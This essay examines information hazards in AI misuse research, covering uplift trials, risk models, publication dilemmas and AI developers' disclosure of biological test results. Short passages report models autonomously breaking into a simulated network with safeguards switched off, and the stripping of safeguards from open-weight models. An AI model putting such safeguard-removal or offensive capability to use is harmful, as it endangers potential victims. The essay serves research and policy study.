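# Information hazards in research on catastrophic AI misuse

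## What an information hazard is and how misuse research creates one

An information hazard is a risk that true information, once it spreads, causes harm or helps someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *Information Hazards* (2011). His definition covers information that might spread as well as information that already has, so a document in a locked drawer counts if it could leak. The definition excludes false information, however harmful.

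The concept applies to AI because companies, governments and academics now test whether AI models could help someone commit catastrophic misuse. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on a very large scale, especially with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. To run such a test, researchers must first work out in some detail how the harm would come about, and what they learn may help people who want to cause it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for publishing test results, warn that certain details of these tests could help malicious users misuse AI systems. Researchers therefore withhold some findings and choose not to run some experiments.

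### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom lists six ways information can carry risk from one person to another, three of which matter for misuse research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the combination of a safe or, in Bostrom's example, a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A successful demonstration also shows rivals that the effort can pay off.

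An attention hazard is the added risk from pointing people to a dangerous idea or fact that was already available. Bostrom argues that this can help an attacker, who must search through countless ways to do harm, most of them useless, because a public debate about a society's worst vulnerabilities narrows the search. People often overlook this and dismiss the hazard because the material is already public. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) reproduces an al-Qaeda message of 15 April 1999 about chemical and biological weapons, whose writer remarked that the group had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". One message is weak evidence of a whole organisation's motives, but attackers rarely describe this mechanism in writing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older case, in which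 states publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols and Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and began to develop its own.

Secrecy can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth finding. Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright that Bostrom calls "rather dull", and the book became a bestseller.

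How hazardous a fact is depends on who might read it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a terrorist has it but lacks the means to use it. They also distinguish a few sophisticated attackers from a large number of unskilled ones. The sophisticated attackers probably know the easy facts already, or can rediscover them, so publishing those facts helps them little. But many of the unskilled attackers might never reach even an easy insight alone. Much of the worry about AI and biology concerns this second group, because a chatbot can explain things to a novice.

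Very little of biology is hazardous in this sense. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built *BioTIER* (2026) to test whether AI models refuse the right questions. They distinguish the "tiny fraction" of information that could enable catastrophe from a much larger body of useful science. Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear line around that fraction. Both can be right if there is little hazardous information but its boundary is unclear. Misuse research is unusual because it has to work close to that information on purpose.

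### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes it from the earlier step of making a taxonomy of risks. The taxonomy identifies which capabilities would be worrying, and the evaluation checks whether a particular model has them. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that the model answers. In others, called red-teaming, people play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. Developers publish the results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards.

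Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. A model that answers hard questions may still provide no uplift over a search engine. If 10% of people complete a task with only the internet, and 15% complete it with the internet and an AI model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. An uplift trial measures this by comparing people with and without AI access, ideally assigned at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The caution is reasonable, since people in a trial may do no better with AI, or may do worse.

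### How a safety test produces something hazardous

A team that wants to know whether a new model would help an untrained person carry out a biological attack begins by writing a threat model. This sets out who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and which steps lie between the intention and the harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, recommends tasks that correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. This is good measurement, but it requires someone to draw up the pathway and have experts check it, which is work that an attacker would otherwise have to do. *ABC-Bench* therefore also recommends that designers minimise information hazards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, goes further in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.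 It would share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and would keep those for the gravest threats mostly private even there.

Next the team needs questions, with correct answers to mark against. Questions whose answers anyone could look up would reveal little about what the model adds, so the useful ones ask for knowledge that is hard to find. Once specialists have written and verified the answers, the answer key is itself a data hazard. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for instance, gave results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) criticises the report for not including a sample question, without which readers could not tell whether the test asked for simple facts or for something harder. The Forum suggests printing one example with the hazardous part removed,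 such as the name of a virus.

Then the team runs the test, often on several models, and tries to get the best performance from each, since a weaker effort would understate the danger. The test produces a ranking of which models help most and a record of the techniques that improved their performance. Either could save an attacker time. The Forum asks researchers to name the models they tested but not to draw undue attention to an especially vulnerable one. Some researchers withhold the names altogether. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies with human participants, lists a 2024 red-team exercise in which 15 small teams worked with either the web alone or the web and an AI model. The researchers found no significant uplift (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two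 times in three) but still kept the models anonymous.

The last product is the analysis, which may show where people got stuck and whether AI got them past the obstacle. It can be the most sensitive one. Lewis and colleagues compare misuse to a puzzle that needs several pieces of information, in which the hardest piece to discover is the greatest hazard because revealing it removes the most difficulty. A study that identifies the hardest piece creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because an attacker can learn from it where to spend time and money, even if it contains no hint of how to obtain that piece.

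A null result, one in which AI made no measurable difference, can also help an attacker, who can skip approaches that others have found don't work. *Trade Secret Valuation in IP Disputes*, published in Business Law Today, explains that the US Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979 treats the results of long research proving that "a certain process will not work" as valuable because a competitor could use them. The meaning of a null result from an uplift trial also depends on the underlying scores. If nearly everyone in both groups completed a stage, the stage is easy without AI, but if nearly everyone failed, AI did not help participants get past it.

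How much a null result reveals depends on the quality of the study. A null result from fifteen small teams cannot rule out a moderate effect, so it tells an attacker little and should reassure the public only a little. One from a large, precise trial would tell an attacker more and give the public more reassurance. The Forum reports that some experts want greater openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can review the claim. When a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum allows researchers to publish little beyond an overall risk level. However, a reader who knows this rule can infer from an unusually short report that the model may have crossed the threshold.

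### Safety, commerce and the state

Safety is only one reason to keep a result secret. Bostrom distinguishes enemy hazard, where information strengthens someone who may mean us harm, from intellectual property hazard, where a firm obtains something valuable that belongs to a rival. A developer's biology test can create both. The Forum's guidance on methods to share only with trusted networks covers both "too sensitive" material and proprietary material, such as a custom-built benchmark. One could tell the two apart by asking whether the material would still be worth keeping secret if the developer had no competitors, but outsiders usually cannot answer that without seeing it. Bostrom takes information hazards seriously but warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

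State classification differs from both in that a government makes the decision, and it may do so for reasons unrelated to whether a fact would help anyone build a weapon. *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that a government protects what it knows about an adversary's activities and capabilities partly so that it can keep predicting them. A classified file on a terrorist group may therefore reveal how much the authorities know even if it contains nothing of technical use to an attacker. A 1970 US defence policy, which FAS also documents, required officials to weigh the advantages of open circulation against the advantages to a potential enemy. Lewis and colleagues cite a 1985 US policy of keeping fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and they name classification and export control as the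 ways governments make exceptions.

Evaluators also have a scientific reason to keep test questions private. If the questions end up in later models' training data, those models may score well from memory. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* treats this as a separate concern from redaction for safety, and argues that publishing a single example would preserve many of the benefits of a private test.

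### The risk equation

Researchers want these findings in order to judge how large the risk is. A simple estimate multiplies five terms, each of them a risk parameter:

expected yearly harm = number of capable actors × chance that each attempts an attack × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that safeguards fail to stop it × size of the harm

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people are capable of an attack, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given year, that one attempt in five would succeed if nobody intervened, that safeguards fail half the time, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, which is the average effect of one catastrophe about every thousand years. Because the terms are multiplied, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the result.

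Research on each term faces a different obstacle. Capable actors are those with the skill and resources to make a serious attempt, and AI affects this term mainly through uplift, which increases their number. The direct way to measure this increase would be an uplift trial on the dangerous task itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that researchers who carried out or published such a study might inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use a substitute task, a harmless procedure that resembles the dangerous one.

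The chance that each actor attempts an attack depends on intent, and police and intelligence services hold much of the evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues note that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on state actors. For a biological weapon, the chance that an attempt succeeds depends on facts about pathogens and laboratory work. In this field, governments and funders place special rules on dual-use research, meaning research that could serve harmful ends as well as good ones.

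Safeguards include an AI model's refusals, suppliers' checks on orders, and police work. Developers know the most about refusals and have both safety and commercial reasons to say little about them. The Forum puts information about specific model vulnerabilities in its most private tier, at least until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The size of the harm is easier to study for cyberattacks, which have a long record of real incidents, than for engineered epidemics, which have none. Experiments that would make estimates of an epidemic's harm more precise could produce some of the most hazardous information in biology.

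Published models break the risk into somewhat different factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected annual financial loss by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. It counts attempts because the same actor can attack many times a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) computes a similar product for each route to harm and weights it by how a developer releases the model.

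*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, and its model is the closest match to the five terms. Righetti counts people, estimates what share could make a virus, removes those the authorities would catch or stop, and multiplies by the share who would try, the chance that an outbreak takes hold and the deaths that would follow. The central estimate is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic per year without further help from AI. It rises to about 1% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The ranges around both figures are wide.

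Righetti calculates the risk separately for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else, because ability and intent differ between these groups. In the AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus rises from about 1% to about 11%, and Righetti also doubles the share of capable graduates who would try. A trial of laboratory skill would measure only the first change. Because the terms multiply, leaving out the second would halve the estimated risk from these graduates.

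## How researchers decide what to publish and what to withhold

A researcher who holds a hazardous result can treat the decision as a comparison. Publishing is worthwhile when

gain to defenders and critics > added chance of catastrophe × size of the catastrophe

The benefits of publishing include better protection and the correction of mistakes, since critics can only check work they can read. The added chance of a catastrophe counts only attackers who would not otherwise have found the information. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a result would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000 if attackers had no other way to get it, but 60% of the attackers who might use it would have found it anyway. The added chance is then four in a million. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, publishing would cause four deaths on average, and it is worth doing if it saves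 more than four lives.

Researchers never have figures for how much a result would help attackers or defenders, but comparing the two shows what they would need to find out. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the facts that make a publication more useful to one side or the other. It considers only security and deliberately leaves out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and wider public involvement in research. A result could therefore help attackers slightly more than defenders and still be worth publishing. But when the possible harm is a pandemic, even a tiny added chance of one may outweigh those other benefits.

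### What attackers would have found anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that researchers can worry less about publishing information that an attacker might discover independently or hear from other attackers. They don't accept the same argument for information that the attacker might read in someone else's paper. A researcher who thinks another group will publish next year may well be right, but if every group reasons like that, every group publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

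How much a publication helps attackers also depends on their skill. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. Working code mostly helps weaker teams, because a strong team could have written it from the paper, while a deep insight mostly helps strong teams that could not quite have reached it alone.

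Whether information is already available is also a matter of degree. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, discusses a team that built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, in a laboratory. Specialists already knew this was possible, but most other people did not until news coverage spelled out what the work implied. Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks that even citing hazardous public material does some harm, because each link makes scattered details easier to find. His article therefore gives no citations for its remarks about what is already online, so readers have to take them on trust.

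Lewis and colleagues add that a hazard can grow with time, for instance when a technique an attacker would need is about to become much cheaper. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophic hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. This caution can go too far, since almost any finding in biology could conceivably help an attacker. In a guide to Bostrom's concept, the research group Convergence Analysis suggests using only the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to all of biology.

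### One optimistic team is enough

Researchers cannot take back a published result. When the benefits and risks of publishing look about equal, this favours waiting, since they can still publish later. It also means that when several teams have the same result, the team most optimistic about publishing it decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

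Suppose five teams independently reach a result that is too dangerous to publish. Each team cares only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With twenty teams, it is 88%. In general, if each of N teams has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The group as a whole is biased towards publishing even though no team is reckless or biased, because any one team can act for all of them.

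The unilateralist's curse matters most for results that are somewhat harmful, since few careful teams would mistake a plainly catastrophic result for a safe one. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each team estimates the value of publishing with a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single team wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. With four teams, the chance that at least one publishes is about half.

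One remedy comes from auctions, which have a similar problem. The winning bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. A research team can likewise suppose that it is the most optimistic team and ask whether it would still want to publish. Another remedy is a majority vote. With the numbers above, three of the five teams would have to make the same mistake, which has a probability of just under 1%. These figures hold only if the teams err independently. If all five rely on the same flawed risk assessment, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will help little.

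Voting also requires the teams to know about each other and discuss the result, and that discussion may spread the hazard. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also consider deferring to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could resolve the safety questions together, which they largely did at the Asilomar conference the following February. Requiring every team's consent would be simpler, but it would withhold too much. If each of five teams has an independent 10% chance of being too cautious, at least one will block a beneficial publication 41% of the time.

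Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. They note that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. An online critique, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a little more unilateralism helped. Another essay, *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse is not a flaw of collective action as such, and that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. That seems right, but it assumes that researchers know they are in such a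 situation and roughly how many others are too. A count of good and bad historical outcomes is a poor guide where one bad outcome could outweigh all the good ones.

### Deciding before the experiment

Lewis and colleagues, like Esvelt, want researchers to make the decision earlier, ideally before anyone has produced the hazardous result. Lewis and colleagues point out that a late attempt to suppress a finding can backfire, because a public dispute draws attention to it. They include the dispute that began in 2011 over two bird flu papers among the cases where people might have foreseen the problem.

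Esvelt blames the incentives of science. Researchers keep their plans to themselves so that rivals can't do the work first, which means nobody can suggest a safer experiment. In the horsepox case, he thinks colleagues could have proposed ways to get the same benefits with less risk. He wants experts to review the most worrying virology plans in confidence before the work starts.

The same comparison can also favour openness. Esvelt and colleagues published their work on gene drives, which spread engineered changes through wild populations, after consulting experts from several fields. The experts agreed that misuse would be difficult because a gene drive spreads slowly, is easy to detect, and can be overwritten by another one. These facts all concern what defenders could do, and together they tipped the comparison towards publishing.

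It has also become easier for scientists to avoid the traditional checkpoint, a journal's decision to accept a paper, because they can post preprints online before any journal has reviewed them. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) cite an analysis in which only 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. For data and code that are too risky to post openly, they recommend controlled access, which lets only approved people use the material under agreed conditions. Medicine already handles patient records this way. A British database of family doctors' records, for example, is open only to researchers who have been vetted along with their research plans, and some systems run a researcher's code on data that the researcher never sees. The industry's disclosure tiers apply a similar idea to AI tests.

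Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that controlled access may obstruct honest scientists without stopping determined attackers. If administrators judge applicants by their institution's record, they may also shut out good researchers from less established institutions.

### Evidence that only insiders can see

If researchers withhold their most alarming results, the public evidence will understate the danger, and outsiders will have to take the researchers' word for the rest. Critics object that nobody can test a claim that rests on withheld results. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public studies of whether AI models could help with biological attacks and found many of them speculative or unclear about their methods. Anthropic's report on Claude 3, for example, mentioned "minor uplift" over the internet without stating how many people took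 part. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern. Current models are far more capable than the 2024 models that conclusion was about, but the complaint about unclear methods does not depend on capability.

Secrecy can also leave honest mistakes uncorrected, because a researcher who has misread a frightening example and can't show it to anyone may go on believing it for years. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. A government or company that wants a new law could also claim to have secret evidence that doesn't exist or doesn't support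 the law. The public case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied heavily on intelligence about weapons that inspectors never found.

Defenders of secrecy reply that responsible researchers would withhold the details of a real danger, so their silence does not count against them. They add that democracies already make laws about espionage and nuclear secrets based on intelligence the public cannot see. Both points are fair, but neither gives an outsider much reason to believe a particular claim, because researchers with a weak case could withhold the details too.

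How much a claim of hidden evidence should change a listener's belief depends on how often people make such claims when they are wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If researchers would claim to have hidden evidence 90% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it isn't, hearing the claim should raise that estimate to 33%. If an independent reviewer who sees the evidence would endorse the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the endorsement should raise the same 20% to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the critics should give hidden evidence some weight, though they are right that most of that weight has to come from someone other than the people making the claim. Researchers can also help by publishing what is safe to publish, such as the study's design and the result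 that would have changed their minds.

### Delay works when there is a patch

Researchers can also delay publication, as is routine in cybersecurity. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes the program, gives it time to write a fix, called a patch, and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less.

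Delaying publication is much less useful if defenders can't use the time to prepare. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages and held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting several. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison misleading, because no patch could fix the public's habit of trusting fluent text.

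Test results about hacking ability are in some ways easier to publish than the flaws themselves. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network. The institute gave the network stronger security than its earlier ones and did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The test favored the models because no security team was watching, a setup error gave them a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking help.

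The institute named the models and published their success rates. This creates an attention hazard, because criminals learn which models are worth trying. But the success rates don't tell anyone how to break into a particular company, and the public versions of the models have safeguards. Defenders could also act on the news immediately. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. By contrast, the models used in the 2024 biological red-team exercise were not named.

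Biological vulnerabilities often have no equivalent of a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. Even where scientists can make a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it takes much longer than updating software. Attackers may therefore be able to use a publication before defenders can, even if both read it on the same day. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders at all. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker. The case for publishing is stronger where scientists could develop an effective treatment reasonably quickly.

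Some biological defences are software, including the tools that suppliers use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A researcher who finds a weakness in one of these tools can report it privately, much as in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity researchers often prove that a flaw is real by building a working attack, but *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that a practical demonstration of a biosecurity flaw may add to the information hazard. It advises taking as few steps as possible towards an actual biological danger and leaving any laboratory work to professionals in a secure setting.

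Patching can also fail, so the contrast with cybersecurity is imperfect. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports AI-discovered flaws in internet-connected devices and links them to the continuing weakness of critical infrastructure. Such equipment is often harder to update than a phone. The number of reports may also be a problem. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, Anthropic has started sending AI-written reports that no human has reviewed to open-source projects that ask for them. Maintainers hear about flaws sooner, but they have to work out which reports are correct. The US government has a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate this kind of work. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026)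 called its promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

The convention is also not binding. For *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, Poireault (2026) interviewed a researcher who had published more than 30 demonstration attacks without first disclosing the flaws they exploited.

### Whether AI can rediscover a secret

Withholding a result gives defenders time to prepare until an attacker finds it independently, and capable AI models may shorten that time. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of rediscovering a withheld result, and defenders need three years to prepare. The result then has a 73% chance of staying secret long enough. If AI raises the yearly chance of rediscovery to 50%, the chance of it staying secret for three years falls to about 13%.

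This seems to be happening already for software flaws. The security company Irregular runs a test called FrontierCyber, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A flaw that one person finds with such a model may not stay secret for long, because other people can run the same search. This weakens the case for keeping flaws secret to exploit them later. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires the US government to change how it decides which ones to keep for its own offensive operations.

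Biology is probably different, mainly because answers are harder to check. A model that identifies a possible software flaw can often run the program to see whether the attack works, but testing a model's proposal about a pathogen may take weeks of laboratory work. AI is therefore likely to rediscover secrets that follow from combining published facts well before those that came from experiments. If so, withholding a general idea will protect the public for less time than withholding measured data. Direct evidence on this is scarce because a researcher who got a model to reconstruct a withheld finding would have created another copy of the hazard.

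AI also changes who belongs in the Goldilocks zone. A model that can explain a difficult paper adds people who could not have used it before, which makes publishing more dangerous. But publishing matters less if a model can work out the finding itself, because people who would otherwise have needed the paper then leave the zone. Current models might well be able to explain a given result but not work it out, and in that case better AI is a reason for more restraint. Once a model can do both, withholding the paper protects only against people who lack the model or whose requests it refuses.

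At that point, control over the model matters more than control over the paper. Companies can make their closed models refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later reported a gap of about four months, though the institute cautioned that open models might take longer to match the biggest recent jumps. The institute sees this gap as a chance for defenders who have the strongest closed models to prepare. A few months is enough time to find and patch many software flaws, but rarely enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

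## What AI developers leave out of their published test results

AI developers must decide what to publish at almost every release, because most of the leading companies now issue a model report that includes safety tests. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum set out its member companies' preliminary thinking on biological tests and sorted the information into three tiers. The Forum would share an item more widely only if it was highly confident that doing so would create no information hazard or attention hazard.

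| Who may see it | Items that normally stay in this tier | Items that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Research question; field of biology; outline of the methods; methods for public benchmarks; results on public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Full threat models; detailed interpretation of results; ways of enhancing the model |
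| The developer and a few others who need it | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

The public items cover what a developer tested and roughly what it found. For a benchmark, the Forum wants developers to publish the model's accuracy and a general risk level, such as medium or high, before and after safeguards. For a study with human participants, it wants them to publish the participants' expertise in biology and experience with the model. It also asks researchers to disclose weaknesses, such as a sample too small to detect an effect.

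Trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers, key vendors and selected researchers, would receive most of what a critic needs. For instance, they would receive the detailed interpretation, which explains how a score on a harmless test leads to a judgement about real harm. Someone who has only the score cannot check that reasoning. The Forum would also share the in-depth methods of uplift trials only with these networks, or keep them private altogether, so the public might learn a trial's headline result without learning exactly what the participants had to do.

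Experts disagreed about whether developers should publish their "model enhancements", the extra tools, training or prompting that testers use to raise a model's score. Many wanted them published, but the Forum found too little consensus and suggests publishing something more general, such as the number of hours testers spent. Even that would help a good deal, because a low score after two hours of effort is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after two months.

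The private tier covers flaws in a particular model that an attacker could exploit, the data that made a model better at biology, and unpublished test questions. A developer can still announce that it left material such as virology papers out of the training data.

### When the result decides what is public

Eight of the Forum's eighteen items can change tier depending on what the test finds. For example, the usual advice to name the models no longer applies if the results reveal a flaw in one of them that could significantly increase biological risk. In footnotes, the Forum also says researchers may describe the branch of biology and the participants' background vaguely if the results are worrying. The guidance on naming models is not fully consistent, because the Forum also favours naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can work on the problem, and does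 not explain which rule applies to a public model with a serious unfixed flaw.

The experts who want developers to be more open about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability want that openness to cover every item. If such a claim is true, a description of what the model did in the test contains little that an attacker could use. The claim also matters more than most, because the developer may rely on it to justify releasing the model with lighter safeguards. If the test was too easy to pass or the testers did not try hard enough, outsiders can discover the mistake only by seeing how the test worked.

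This argument is convincing for facts about a test's quality, such as the hours of effort and the scoring rules. It is weaker for the test's contents, since an answer key is just as hazardous even if the model got every question wrong.

### A checklist for readers

McCaslin and colleagues approached the same problem from the side of the outside reader. STREAM, which they published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria fall into six groups:

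- **Threat relevance (3 criteria).** Which attacker and which ability the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks that ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading (9).** How many questions there were, who wrote and checked the answers, and how people or an automated grader marked the responses.
- **Elicitation (3).** Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to get its best performance.
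- **Performance (3).** Average or maximum scores, their margin of error, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline (5).** How human experts did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it.
- **Interpretation (5).** The developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, what it expects of models in the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

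A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. They grade the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test.

Most items on the checklist, such as the number of questions in a test or the margin of error on a score, have little to do with hazardous information. The developer can leave a sensitive detail out of the public report without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues expect this to come up especially with methods of getting round a model's safeguards. Sample questions only need to be redacted. In their made-up example, black marks replace the pathogen and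 the laboratory steps, but the reader can still see how long the missing passages were and how the question ranked for difficulty.

The two schemes overlap considerably, including on the redacted sample question, but they differ on whether publishing or withholding needs justification. Under the Forum's approach, a developer must be confident that an item is harmless before publishing it, while under STREAM the developer publishes by default and needs an outsider to vouch for what it left out. The difference matters most for elicitation, which would normally stay within trusted networks under the Forum's approach and normally be made public under STREAM. The value of the outsider's assurance depends on what that outsider was able to check.

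### What developers disclosed in 2025

Before STREAM existed, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined biological testing at eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no information about whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had done any. Anthropic disclosed the most, with ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Public benchmarks were the easiest tests to interpret, but models were already reaching top scores on most of them. Ho and Berg wrote that for the other tests they could do little more than take the companies' word.

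One example comes from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some of them with help from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who used only the internet. That score was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. That threshold makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores.

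Ho and Berg accept that a developer might hide the marking scheme of such a trial for safety. They doubt that safety explains every omission, because the range of possible scores would be no use to an attacker. Companies also have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. Despite the poor evidence, Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

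*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* supports the view that many omissions had nothing to do with hazards. It applies the STREAM checklist, which its three analysts had all helped to write, to spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one company, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The best-reported test in the Gemini report met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied.

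Many of the missing details were ones that a rival had already published without apparent harm. For example, all three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Only Google gave margins of error, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two gave.

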